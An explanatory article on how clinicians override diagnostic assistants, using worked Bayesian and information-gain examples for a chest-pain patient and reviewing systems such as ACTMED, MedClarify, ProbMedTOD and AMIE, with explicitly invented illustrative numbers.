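# Human oversight of automated diagnostic questioning: overriding questions, forcing findings and stopping early

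## How a diagnostic assistant questions a patient, and where a clinician can step in

A diagnostic assistant is software that asks for findings one after another and ranks the possible diagnoses. A finding is one piece of information about the patient, such as a symptom, a sign or a test result. Some assistants question the patient directly, through a web form or a text chat. Others recommend the next question or test to a clinician, who may or may not follow it. Such software is routine in England. NHS Pathways, the triage system behind the NHS 111 urgent-care line and half of the country's ambulance services, supports the remote assessment of over 15 million calls a year, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. Newer assistants, many of them still research systems, use language models (programs that learn from large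 amounts of text to generate new text) and converse freely with the patient.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that history-taking alone yields 60 to 80% of diagnoses in some settings. An assistant that chooses the questions therefore also chooses much of the evidence, and a clinician who reads only its final list of diagnoses cannot see what other questions would have turned up. This is why overrides are of interest. An override is any act by which a clinician replaces the assistant's choice of question, finding, stopping point or conclusion with another.

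### The questioning loop

The assistant begins with a differential diagnosis, the list of diagnoses still possible, often with a probability for each. It selects a question, uses the answer to revise the list, and then either selects another question or stops and gives its result.

*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the loop in ACTMED, a program that recommends tests to a clinician. ACTMED first estimates the probability that the patient has a particular disease. For each remaining test, a language model simulates several plausible results, and the program calculates how each would change that probability. It then recommends the test with the largest expected change relative to its cost. (This kind of measure is usually called expected information gain, which is how much a question is expected to reduce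 uncertainty.) The clinician carries out the test and adds the real result to the patient's record, and the loop begins again. ACTMED's stopping rule ends the loop when no remaining test is expected to change the estimate enough to matter.

A conversation in ordinary language needs one more step, because patients do not speak in clinical terms. *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which a search tool takes the patient's reply and retrieves the ten nearest symptoms and ten nearest risk factors from the program's vocabulary. A language model then marks each candidate as confirmed, denied or unmentioned. For example, the program records "can't catch my breath" as dyspnea, the medical word for breathlessness. A mistake here puts a false finding into the record, and the calculation gives it the same weight as a true one.

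Where the assistant calculates with probabilities, the revision follows Bayes' rule:

P(diagnosis | answer) = P(answer | diagnosis) × P(diagnosis) ÷ P(answer)

The assistant multiplies the probability of each diagnosis before the answer by the chance of that answer in a patient who has the diagnosis. It then divides each product by P(answer), the sum of the products over all the diagnoses, so that the results add up to 1. Each result is a posterior probability, the probability of a diagnosis given the findings so far, and becomes the starting probability for the next question.

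### A patient with chest pain

Suppose a patient has chest pain and the assistant considers only three explanations: a pulmonary embolism (a clot blocking an artery in the lung), pneumonia, and muscle or rib pain. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic and have no clinical validity.

| | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia | Muscle or rib pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
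| Chance of fever | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the chest is tender to pressure | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Chance of one swollen leg | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The assistant asks about fever, and the patient has none. The chance of having no fever is 0.85 with an embolism, 0.20 with pneumonia and 0.95 with muscle or rib pain. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.085, 0.060 and 0.570, which add up to 0.715. Dividing each by that sum gives 11.9% for embolism, 8.4% for pneumonia and 79.7% for muscle or rib pain. Embolism is now slightly more likely, although the absence of fever is hardly a sign of a clot. Most patients with an embolism have no fever, so embolism gains part of the probability that pneumonia loses.

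Next the assistant asks whether the chest hurts when pressed, and it does. The three products are 0.085 × 0.10 = 0.0085, 0.060 × 0.10 = 0.0060 and 0.570 × 0.80 = 0.4560, which add up to 0.4705.

| Findings so far | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia | Muscle or rib pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| No fever | 11.9% | 8.4% | 79.7% |
| No fever, chest tender | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.9% |

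After two answers, the harmless explanation looks much more likely than any other. Nobody has yet examined the patient's legs, where a clot that reaches the lung often begins.

The second multiplication assumes that the findings are independent given the diagnosis. For instance, it assumes that pneumonia patients with a fever are just as likely to have a tender chest as those without. Working programs make the same assumption. Saley and colleagues calculate as if exactly one disease were present and multiply together the chances of all the symptoms the patient has confirmed or denied, which keeps the calculation quick enough to run during a conversation. But fever and chills tend to occur together, so a program that multiplies in both counts much of the same evidence twice. The calculation also can't handle a patient who has pneumonia and has strained a rib muscle by coughing, because that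 patient belongs in two columns of the table at once.

### Three kinds of assistant

Fixed protocols and rule trees don't use probabilities. In a simple tree, each answer determines the next question until the path ends in a recommendation. NHS Pathways covers problems in order of urgency, starting with life-threatening ones, which trigger an ambulance response, as RCGP explains. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a chatbot that uses 100 yes-or-no flowcharts from a family guide by the American Medical Association. A language model picks the flowchart and interprets the replies, and the program moves to the next box only after a definite yes or no. Some rule-based systems choose their questions as they go. *A logic-based decision support system for the diagnosis of headache disorders* (Costabile, Catalano and colleagues,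 2020) describes HEAD-ASP, which is built from the international headache criteria. For each possible question, HEAD-ASP counts how many diagnoses a yes would settle and how many a no would settle, and takes the smaller count as the score. It asks the highest-scoring question and stops once it has marked every diagnosis in its set as compatible or not compatible with the answers.

Probabilistic models do the arithmetic of the chest-pain example on a larger scale. The most common form is the Bayesian network, a diagram of risk factors, diseases and symptoms in which each link has a number for its strength. In one case from Saley and colleagues, a patient has coughed for three weeks and recently brought up blood. The network calculates an 89% probability of tuberculosis and 5% each for bronchitis and pneumonia, and the program asks about chills or fever. The main attraction of these models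 is that a clinician can inspect every number behind such a result. However, Saley and colleagues had too few patient notes to measure how often each disease causes each symptom, so they asked a language model to estimate the strengths. The arithmetic behind the 89% is correct, but its inputs are estimates. A language model also writes the final five diagnoses, and it may depart from the network's ranking when the conversation points elsewhere.

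Language-model agents carry out the whole loop in text. Tu and colleagues describe how AMIE, a research system from Google, works through three steps before each reply. It first summarises the patient's symptoms and history, writes a current differential, notes what information is missing and rates its confidence. It then drafts a reply with further questions, and finally revises the draft for accuracy, repetition and tone. Other designs are looser. The instructions in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) let the model ask the patient one question, request one test or give a diagnosis at each turn, and cap the number of turns. The basic version of *MeDxAgent* (2026) has one agent for questions and another for diagnoses. The question agent does not receive the current list of diagnoses, and the consultation ends when the diagnosis agent reports at least 95% confidence. A reader can recompute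 the 96.9% in the chest-pain table from its inputs and dispute any one of them, but cannot do this with the agent's reported 95%, although the two figures look alike.

### The four points of intervention

A clinician can intervene in which question the assistant asks, what finding it records, when it stops asking and what it concludes. The kind of assistant largely determines how easy each intervention is.

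A clinician who changes the question changes what evidence the assistant receives. After "no fever", a doctor who suspects a clot might look at the legs before pressing on the chest. ACTMED, by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, lets the clinician override a suggested test and query the program again with the result of another. A rule tree is less flexible because the choice of flowchart fixes every question that can follow. In tests on 2,000 simulated opening statements, TriageMD picked the right flowchart 84.7% of the time, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot yet detect a wrong pick or recover from it. Its reading of simulated replies was acceptable in 99.1% of cases, a standard that allows it to stay on the same question and ask again. A supervisor would therefore do well to check the flowchart first. Clinicians can also edit the flowcharts, but an edit changes the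 questions for every later patient.

A clinician can also correct a finding. For example, "no fever" means little if the patient took paracetamol an hour ago. A clinician who notices something the assistant never asked about can enter it by hand, which makes it a forced finding. The software has to take these changes into account. HEAD-ASP can do so because it keeps no memory between questions. Costabile and colleagues explain that it receives the full history of answers each time and works out the diagnoses afresh, so an answer that has been corrected no longer affects the result. Infermedica's commercial engine likewise takes the patient's findings as a list with every request, and returns the next question, a ranking of the most probable conditions and a flag that indicates whether to stop.

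That flag is advice, and the interview can continue past it. Infermedica recommends that most users follow it, but suggests that developers building on the engine consider the number of questions answered and the probability of the leading conditions. A clinician may therefore end the questions before the assistant would, or continue them after it has finished. For example, an assistant set to stop at 95% would stop with muscle or rib pain at 96.9%, and a doctor who wanted to know about the legs would have to override the stop.

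The last way a doctor can step in is to reject the conclusion, which leaves the calculation unchanged. The doctor may diagnose an embolism, but the table still shows 1.8%. If the doctor's reason is a finding that the assistant lacks, entering it would let the software take it into account. If the reason is that the starting probabilities do not suit this patient, entering more findings will not correct them, and rejecting the conclusion is the right choice.

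### Interviewing the patient or advising the clinician

What it means to override an assistant depends on who deals with the patient. Some assistants only advise the clinician and have no contact with the patient. With HEAD-ASP a physician operates the web page, and with ACTMED the clinician reviews each suggestion and carries out the test. The clinician can override such an assistant by doing something other than what it suggests. The only mechanism needed is a way to enter the result so that the next suggestion takes it into account.

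An assistant that interviews the patient continues unless somebody intervenes, so somebody must watch the interview or read the record later. On the NHS telephone lines, call handlers who have no clinical training but are specially trained for the task take calls with the software's help, and clinicians are available to advise or take over. The same set of rules can also serve both patients and clinicians. NHS Pathways, for example, underlies an online self-assessment service for patients and a consultation system for clinicians who give remote advice. A doctor can therefore easily skip a question that a patient would answer alone on a screen.

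AMIE's trial with real patients shows how much the second arrangement limits a clinician's choices. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 patients chatted with AMIE before an urgent-care appointment in Boston. The patient had the first chance to correct findings, because AMIE summarised what it had understood and invited corrections before offering any assessment. A physician watched each chat over a video link, with instructions to interrupt it for certain safety reasons or at the patient's request, and to correct errors with the patient straight afterwards. A different clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment, which took place up to five days later. The protocol gave neither of them a way to replace one of AMIE's questions with another during the chat. The clinician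 at the appointment could ask anything, but by then the patient had seen AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

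## Replacing or skipping the assistant's next question

A doctor who looks at the patient's legs before pressing on the chest disagrees with the assistant about which question is best. Many probabilistic assistants calculate the expected information gain of each question and pick the one with the highest. This calculation can be done by hand for the chest-pain example, and it ranks looking at the legs last.

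### Scoring a question in bits

Expected information gain rests on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a list of diagnoses is:

Entropy = sum over all diagnoses of p × log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability of each diagnosis, and entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is 0 bits when one diagnosis is certain and 1 bit when the list has two equally likely diagnoses. The starting list in the example (10% embolism, 30% pneumonia, 60% muscle or rib pain) has an entropy of 0.332 + 0.521 + 0.442 = 1.295 bits.

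The expected information gain of a yes-or-no question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

Gain = entropy now − [P(yes) × entropy after yes + P(no) × entropy after no]

The table implies that 28.5% of such patients would have a fever. A yes would make pneumonia 84% likely and leave 0.774 bits of entropy, while a no would leave 0.926 bits. The average is 0.285 × 0.774 + 0.715 × 0.926 = 0.883 bits, so the gain is 1.295 − 0.883 = 0.41 bits. The same steps give the other two rows.

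| Question | Chance of yes | Expected information gain | Embolism after yes | Embolism after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever? | 28.5% | 0.41 bits | 5.3% | 11.9% |
| Chest tender to pressure? | 52.0% | 0.38 bits | 1.9% | 18.8% |
| One swollen leg? | 8.5% | 0.06 bits | 47.1% | 6.6% |

### Why a doctor might ask the lowest-ranked question

The leg question scores badly because the answer is usually no, and a no barely changes the probabilities. But a yes would raise the probability of embolism from 10% to 47%, far more than either of the other questions could. It would also raise the entropy from 1.30 to 1.48 bits, because embolism and muscle pain would then be almost equally likely. That rise counts against the question, even though a yes is the answer that should alarm the doctor most.

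Information gain also doesn't account for how dangerous a missed diagnosis is. A bit that separates pneumonia from a strained muscle counts as much as a bit that separates a strained muscle from a clot in the lung, and nearly all of fever's 0.41 bits are of the first kind. If we merge pneumonia and muscle pain into a single category, "not an embolism", and recalculate, fever is worth 0.008 bits, tenderness 0.064 and the swollen leg 0.065. The leg question moves from last to first, although no number in the original table has changed. A doctor who mainly wants to know whether the patient has an embolism is right to prefer it.

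The usual remedy is to weight each question by its value of information, which is the expected harm a clinician avoids by knowing the answer before deciding what to do, minus the burden of getting the answer. Suppose, using invented numbers like the others here, that a missed embolism does 5 units of harm and that a scan that would reveal it imposes 1 unit of burden in money, radiation and delay. The scan is then worthwhile when embolism is more than 20% likely.

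Of 100 patients like this one, 10 have an embolism, and scanning nobody would do 50 units of harm. If the doctor scans only those with a swollen leg, she does 8.5 scans on average and finds 4 of the 10 embolisms. The scans do 8.5 units of harm and the 6 missed embolisms do 30, for a total of 38.5. Checking the legs therefore reduces the harm by 11.5 units, and it takes a few seconds. Asking about fever or tenderness by itself doesn't reduce the harm, because no answer to either question raises the probability of embolism above 20%.

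The result depends heavily on the harm assigned to each error. If a missed embolism does 50 units of harm, a scan is worthwhile above a 2% probability of embolism, so the doctor should already want one at 10%. Looking at the legs first wouldn't change the decision, because the probability is still 6.6% if they look normal. The right override would be to skip the question and order the scan. The method is awkward here because somebody has to put numbers on the harm of a missed clot and an unnecessary scan, and reasonable people will choose different ones. Assistants that score questions only in bits avoid choosing these numbers by treating all errors as equally bad, which is also a value judgment.

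### ACTMED's choice of tests

ACTMED, the test-recommending program from the previous section, uses a different score. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues object to entropy for much the same reason as the swollen leg suggests. Their example is a patient with a 10% chance of disease and a test result that raises it to 60%. Entropy goes up from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, so the result looks like a step backwards. ACTMED instead measures how far the probability moves, in either direction, with a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

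Shift = p₁ × log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the probability of the disease before the test and p₁ is the probability after it. Going from 10% to 60% is a shift of 1.08 bits, and a result that leaves the probability at 10% is a shift of zero. ACTMED averages the shift over ten simulated results for each candidate test.

This helps less than it seems to. In a consistent model, the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, average out to the starting probability. When that holds, the expected shift equals the expected information gain. The swollen leg has an expected shift of 0.06 bits, the same as its information gain, and would still come last. The two scores can only rank tests differently if the probabilities are inconsistent, which can happen in ACTMED because the language model estimates each one separately. In the paper's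 made-up example, a patient's risk of kidney disease starts at 20% and becomes 65% if creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys clear) is high and 22% if it is normal. These probabilities are inconsistent, because no test can make a disease more likely whichever way it comes out. ACTMED shows the clinician its simulated results before the test, and a pair like this is a good reason to distrust the suggestion.

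In practice, the shift score did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it. With GPT-4o as the language model, it was correct on 83.9% of hepatitis C cases, compared with 77.0% for entropy, and it beat entropy by less than one percentage point on diabetes and kidney disease.

The comparison with other ways of choosing tests is more important. Each method could order up to three tests per patient, and the language model then judged whether the patient had the disease. The figures are the percentages of correct judgements with GPT-4o.

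| How the tests were chosen | Hepatitis C | Diabetes | Exam-style cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTMED | 83.9 | 66.8 | 74.6 |
| Language model picks each test itself | 72.9 | 55.0 | 68.1 |
| Same three tests for every patient | 75.7 | 54.8 | 72.3 |
| At random | 65.7 | 58.1 | 64.0 |
| No choice: all tests available | 80.7 | 59.2 | 71.9 |

The hepatitis result is the best evidence for ACTMED, although it comes from only 112 people, half of them healthy. The diabetes result is weaker than it looks because the published error rates imply that about 35% of the women in that dataset had diabetes, so a program that always answered "no diabetes" would be right about 65% of the time. ACTMED's advantage on diabetes came mostly from fewer false alarms. It ranked a random woman with diabetes above a random woman without it 80.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% when the model picked its own tests. On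 kidney disease, even random tests gave 99.5%, so that dataset isn't useful for comparing the methods.

The results also depend on the quality of the simulations. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Llama-70B, an open model, it often produced the same value in all ten draws, so there was almost nothing for the score to measure. Accuracy on hepatitis fell to 69.9%, compared with the 79.3% that Llama reached with all the tests. A clinician would notice the identical values on opening the simulated results, but not from the name of the recommended test alone.

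Three experienced clinicians and two senior medical students gave 450 ratings, five for each of 90 simulated decisions, and found ACTMED's choice of test and the resulting change in risk reasonable in 94.5% of cases. None of them replaced a test during the experiments. The paper presents overriding as a central feature of ACTMED, but it has no data on whether overriding leads to better diagnoses. The raters described where they would depart from the calculation. For example, protocols prescribe a PCR test for suspected COVID-19 whatever its score, and doctors routinely order some broad cancer panels that seldom find anything. ACTMED can divide a test's score by its cost, which might capture some of this, but the researchers set all costs equal because realistic ones would have needed expert input. The score also has no term for the harm of missing a disease, but ACTMED considers one disease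 at a time, so a clinician can ask it about a dangerous one.

Replacing a test also changes the suggestions that follow. In one hepatitis case from the paper, the liver enzyme AST scored 0.316 and a related enzyme, ALT, scored 0.172. Once the AST result was known, ALT's score fell to 0.014 and no remaining test scored above 0.028. The scores apply only to the next step, so a clinician who orders ALT first should expect a new ranking afterwards. Evaluating one candidate test took about 20 seconds in the researchers' setup, so ranking ten candidates would take over three minutes unless the program evaluates them in parallel.

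### MedClarify and ProbMedTOD

ACTMED chooses from a fixed list of tests. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that interviews a patient, so the program has to write its questions as well as choose among them. At each turn a language model lists five candidate diagnoses with confidence scores. For each alternative to the leading diagnosis, it then writes one question designed to find evidence for the alternative and against the leading one. It also writes one exploratory question to find diseases that are not on the list. For every question it works out how the list would change after a yes and after a no.

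MedClarify's score has three parts, none of which reflects how dangerous a disease is. Information gain has a weight of 0.5. The distance between the "yes" list and the "no" list, measured by how closely the diseases are related in the international classification, has a weight of 0.35. The third part, with a weight of 0.15, favors questions that keep the confidence spread over several diagnoses, so that the program doesn't settle on one too soon.

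The information-gain part of MedClarify also gives yes and no equal weight, however unlikely one of them is. In the chest-pain table, the alarming answer to the leg question raises the uncertainty. It makes up 8.5% of cases, but MedClarify would count it as half of them. This would change the question's gain from 0.06 bits to −0.05 bits, which is lower than the zero that a question with no bearing on the diagnosis would score.

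In one of the published dialogues, a 50-year-old man has severe lower chest pain caused by acute pancreatitis. A plain version of the program, which asks questions without scoring them, asks about swollen legs and recent immobility and wrongly diagnoses a heart problem. MedClarify asks about pain spreading to the back, vomiting and alcohol, and correctly diagnoses pancreatitis, but none of its ten questions is about the legs. A test that scores only the final diagnosis gives it full marks, but a supervising doctor might still have wanted to replace one of those questions.

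Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 published cases with simulated patients. They hid everything except the patient's demographics and main symptom. The improvement of about 27 percentage points highlighted in the paper's summary is over a model that asks no questions. MedClarify put the right diagnosis first 5.7 points more often than the plain version, which also asks up to ten questions. So about 21 of the 27 points came from asking questions, and the scoring added the rest. MedClarify also needed slightly fewer questions than the plain version, averaging 8.96 against 9.81. The researchers did not assess whether the questions were clinically appropriate or safe.

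ProbMedTOD, from Saley and colleagues, allows a more direct test of information gain because the researchers tried it with and without that rule. In the full version, a language model chooses each question without a fixed rule, based on the Bayesian network's current probabilities and the conversation so far. In the alternative, the program always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The figures below show how often Qwen3 8B, a small open model, put the correct diagnosis first with simulated patients.

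| Version | 882 synthetic cases | 197 hospital lung cases |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 37% | 38% |
| Network informs the questions only | 38% | 43% |
| Network informs questions and final diagnosis | 48% | 49% |
| Questions by highest information gain | 38% | 31% |

Choosing questions strictly by information gain did no better than the unaided model on the synthetic cases and worse on the hospital cases. Across all the models and datasets, it ranked the correct diagnosis lower than the full version did in six of eight comparisons, tied in one and ranked it higher in one. Saley and colleagues attribute this to short-sightedness, since the best next question may not begin the best series of questions.

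Short-sightedness can't be the whole explanation. Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), in *BALAR*, a general method for choosing clarifying questions, prove a limit on how much information it can lose. If the answers are independent given the true state, asking the most informative question each time yields at least 63% of the information from the best fixed set of the same size. The proof assumes the probabilities are correct, and ProbMedTOD's often weren't. When the network guided Qwen3 4B through the synthetic cases, the correct diagnosis was missing from its final list 29% of the time. In those cases the model ranked the correct diagnosis lower than it had without the network. A program can gain a lot of information by working out which of several wrong diagnoses is the most likely. This seems to me the strongest case for letting a clinician replace questions, because the program won't choose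 a question to test for a disease that the network has ruled out or never contained.

Better language models gained less from this guidance. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, ProbMedTOD's network lowered the share of correct first choices from 70% to 67% on the synthetic cases and raised it from 63% to 64% on the hospital cases. On one of its three datasets, MedClarify improved GPT-5.1 by 2.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the older Llama model. Both papers compare programs with other programs, and neither had a clinician replace a question, so the effect of using a doctor's question instead of the program's has not been measured in any of the three systems.

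### Whether the order of questions matters

Suppose the doctor looks at the legs first and one of them is swollen. The assistant then asks its own two questions and gets the same answers as before. In a consistent probabilistic model, the order of the findings does not change the final result, because Bayes' rule multiplies the same numbers together in either case.

| Step | Assistant's order | Embolism | Doctor's order | Embolism |
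|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10.0% | | 10.0% |
| 1 | No fever | 11.9% | One leg swollen | 47.1% |
| 2 | Chest tender | 1.8% | No fever | 51.9% |
| 3 | One leg swollen | 12.8% | Chest tender | 12.8% |

Both orders end at 12.8%, but after two answers one doctor sees a 1.8% probability of an embolism and the other sees 51.9%. If the interview ends there, they will treat the patient differently, so order matters whenever the questions might stop early. Order also matters because the assistant picks each question based on the answers so far, so replacing the first question may change the second and third. The guarantee covers only the same answers in a different order, and a different question brings in different answers, which can lead to a different diagnosis.

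Language models don't offer even this guarantee. Hager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*, tested open models on hospital records of patients with abdominal disease and found that the order of the information affected their diagnoses. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better. But Wong and colleagues warn that a model that reassesses its confidence at each turn tends to focus on the same few salient details, and that its ranking of diagnoses can become inconsistent from one turn to the next.

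MedClarify applies Bayes' rule between turns to counter this. The result still depends on the order of the questions, because the program flattens the probabilities slightly after each answer to avoid overconfidence. If each turn starts from the flattened list, as the paper's description implies, every earlier answer loses about 9% of its weight at each turn. After ten questions, the first answer would count for about 42% as much as the last. If a clinician inserts an important question early in such an interview, its answer may have lost most of its effect by the end.

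### From programs that led to programs that physicians steer

The early diagnostic programs gave physicians little control over the questions. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe described in *Computer-Based Medical Consultations: MYCIN* (1976), advised on bacterial infections and antibiotic treatment. It worked backwards from its rules and asked the physician for whatever facts a rule needed. The physician could answer that a fact was unknown, or type "WHY" to see the reason for a question, but the program chose the next question. INTERNIST-I, a program for general internal medicine that Miller, Pople and Myers presented in 1982, let the physician enter the first findings and then took over the questioning.

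Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie criticised this arrangement in *The demise of the "Greek Oracle" model for medical diagnostic systems* (1990). In the oracle model, the physician gives the program the problem, answers its questions and waits for a diagnosis. They argued that this wastes what the physician already knows about the patient, and that the physician should steer the program and use it for the parts of the problem where it can help. They based this argument on experience rather than a trial. Miller had helped build INTERNIST-I, and both had worked on its successor, QMR (Quick Medical Reference), which gave physicians the older program's medical knowledge as a set of tools. A physician could look up how a disease presents, or ask which diseases would explain a particular pair of findings, without going through a consultation.

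Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, recommended which feature a pathologist should examine next under the microscope. The pathologist could follow the recommendation or report a different feature and let the program recalculate. Echarghaoui and colleagues credit a 1984 paper on Pathfinder by Eric Horvitz and colleagues with introducing the selection of questions by expected reduction in entropy. ACTMED gives clinicians a similar choice today, but uses a language model instead of Pathfinder's expert-built tables.

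## Entering or forcing findings by hand

A pathologist who told Pathfinder about a feature it had not asked about was also giving it a new finding. A clinician can enter information into an assistant by hand in five ways, which affect the calculation differently. The table starts with the chest-pain patient having a tender chest and no fever, when the probability of an embolism is 1.8%.

| What the clinician does | Example | Embolism afterwards |
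|---|---|---|
| Answers for the patient | The assistant asks about the legs, and the doctor answers that one is swollen | 12.8% |
| Volunteers a finding | The doctor enters the swollen leg before the assistant asks | 12.8% |
| Corrects a recorded answer | The doctor changes "no fever" to "fever" | 3.0% |
| Enters an uncertain finding | The doctor thinks a leg is swollen and enters this with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 | 3.4% |
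| Fixes a diagnosis as true | The doctor sets embolism to "yes" | 100% |

Suppose the hospital orders further tests when the probability of an embolism is above 5%. The patient then gets further tests if the doctor enters the swelling as a fact, but not if she enters it as an impression.

### Findings entered as certain

When a doctor answers for the patient or volunteers a finding, most programs treat the entry as hard evidence, meaning they take it to be certain. If the doctor enters a swollen leg, the program multiplies the running product for each diagnosis by the chance of a swollen leg with that diagnosis. This gives 0.0085 × 0.40 = 0.0034 for embolism, 0.0060 × 0.05 = 0.0003 for pneumonia and 0.4560 × 0.05 = 0.0228 for muscle or rib pain. The three add up to 0.0265, so embolism's share is 12.8%.

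This calculation gives a patient's remark about the leg the same weight as a doctor's tape measurement. Strictly, the 40% should depend on the source, because an examination picks up swelling that patients have not noticed. Peot and Shachter (2013), in *Learning From What You Don't Observe*, use a program for hand disorders that separates signs observed by the doctor from symptoms reported by the patient. If a program has only one entry for both, the record should at least show who made the observation.

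Corrections need more care, because deleting an answer is different from reversing it. If paracetamol may have hidden a fever, the doctor should delete "no fever", which raises the probability of pneumonia from 1.3% to 5.8%. If somebody misread the thermometer and the patient does have a fever, she should reverse the answer, which raises the probability to 48.5%.

The program also has to remove the old answer. If it counted both "fever" and "no fever", it would put the probability of pneumonia at 16.6%. *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (Jensen, 2013) describes a method for withdrawing individual findings from a network and working out what would have followed from a different answer. Language-model assistants usually keep the whole conversation, so the old answer remains in the text above the correction.

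### Findings the doctor is unsure of

Suppose the doctor only glimpsed the patient's legs and thought they looked swollen. Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence, from his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), lets her enter this impression with a likelihood ratio instead of overstating it as a fact or leaving it out. If she would get the same impression from 80% of swollen legs and 20% of normal ones, the ratio is 4 to 1.

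Peng, Zhang and Pan (2010), in *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences*, explain how this works inside a network. The program adds a node for the report ("the doctor thinks the leg is swollen") and links it to the node for the swelling itself. It then treats the report as certain, but not the swelling. In the chest-pain example, this gives each diagnosis the following weight:

Weight = 4 × P(swollen leg | diagnosis) + 1 × P(no swollen leg | diagnosis)

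The weight is 4 × 0.40 + 0.60 = 2.2 for embolism and 4 × 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.15 for the other two diagnoses. The products are 0.0187, 0.0069 and 0.5244, which add up to 0.5500, so embolism is now 3.4% likely. The ratio would have to be a little over 8 to 1 to bring the probability of embolism above 5%.

"80% sure" can also mean that the doctor has considered everything she knows about this patient and concluded that there is an 80% chance that the leg is swollen. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, fits this case. It takes a weighted average of the results for a leg that is definitely swollen and one that is definitely normal. This gives 0.8 × 12.8% + 0.2 × 1.1% = 10.5%, which is well above the threshold.

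The two methods differ so much here because the model gave a swollen leg a probability of only 5.6% after "no fever" and "chest tender". Pearl's method, with a ratio of 4 to 1, raises this to only 19%, while Jeffrey's rule sets it to 80%. *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) analyses both methods and traces the difference to what the person has to specify. Pearl's method needs only the strength of the evidence, while Jeffrey's rule needs the resulting belief, which also depends on what the person believed before. The paper also shows how to convert one into the other. For this patient, an 80% belief in the swelling corresponds to a ratio of about 67 to 1.

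*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) finds a similar gap with a test for a disease that 1% of people have. A definite positive result makes the disease 15% likely. If the reader is 80% sure the result was positive, Jeffrey's rule gives 12% and Pearl's method gives 3%. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct a belief and Pearl's method to add evidence to it, but admits that this advice is vague. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) criticises most earlier comparisons for not taking a position on when each method is appropriate.

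A slider labelled "How sure are you?" is therefore a bad way to enter a finding. One doctor would set it to 80% to describe how well she could see, and another to describe her conclusion. It would help if the assistant showed the resulting probability of swelling, since a doctor who has just felt a swollen calf would see at once that 19% is wrong. The terms used in software can also mislead. *An explication of uncertain evidence in Bayesian networks* (Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues, 2015) lists nine packages that accepted likelihood ratios in April 2014. Four of them called these "soft evidence", a term other authors reserve for a probability that the program must adopt as given.

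Likelihood ratios from separate observations can safely be multiplied in any order. But if the doctor enters the same glimpse twice, or a nurse copies it into a second field, the program multiplies the two ratios to get 16 to 1. The probability of embolism then reaches 6.9%, and the patient gets a test because of the duplicate entry. With Jeffrey's rule, by contrast, a later entry can shift the probability set by an earlier one, so the order of entry can change the result.

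### What a volunteered finding leaves unmentioned

Peot and Shachter argue that a volunteered finding should not have the same effect as an answer to a question, as it does in the table at the start of this section. A closed question, such as "Do you have a rash?", asks for one piece of information, while an open question, such as "What is bothering you today?", lets the patient choose what to mention. A patient who answers the open question with "I have a rash" has also given the doctor reason to think he doesn't have crushing chest pain, because he would have mentioned it. A program that records only the rash misses this and asks about diseases that nothing has suggested.

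Their remedy needs two numbers for each symptom. Reportability, R, is the chance that a patient who has the symptom will mention it. Reporting bias, B, is how many times more likely patients are to mention the symptom when they have it than to mention that they don't. Silence then has its own likelihood ratio:

Ratio for silence = (1 − R) ÷ (1 − R/B)

In one example, a rash has a reportability of 0.95 and a bias of 5. Patients with a rash fail to mention it 5% of the time, and patients without a rash don't report one 81% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is 0.06, so failing to mention a rash divides the odds of having one by about 16.

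Peot and Shachter tried this on the program for hand disorders, which a surgeon had built for a clinic where more than three quarters of the patients have carpal tunnel syndrome. They entered three typical symptoms of cubital tunnel syndrome, a nerve compression at the elbow. Without the correction, the program rated carpal tunnel syndrome almost as likely as the right answer because it is so common at that clinic. With a reportability of 0.9 and a rising bias, the competing diagnoses became less than a tenth as likely.

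A second example takes severity into account, since people tend to mention the worse symptom first. If a patient mentions a rash but not chest pain, the probability of a heart attack falls from 1% to 0.18%. If the patient mentions chest pain but not a rash, the probability of a rash falls only from 1% to 0.4%.

Treating silence about a symptom as evidence that it is absent assumes that patients know which of their symptoms are serious. Someone with chest pain may not mention a swollen calf because the two seem unrelated, and the program would then wrongly lower the probability of an embolism. Setting a low reportability for the leg would reduce this error. Asking directly about the leg would correct it, because the answer replaces whatever the program inferred from silence. For the same reason, Peot and Shachter doubt that their method changes the final diagnosis much, and expect it mainly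 to change the order of the closed questions that follow.

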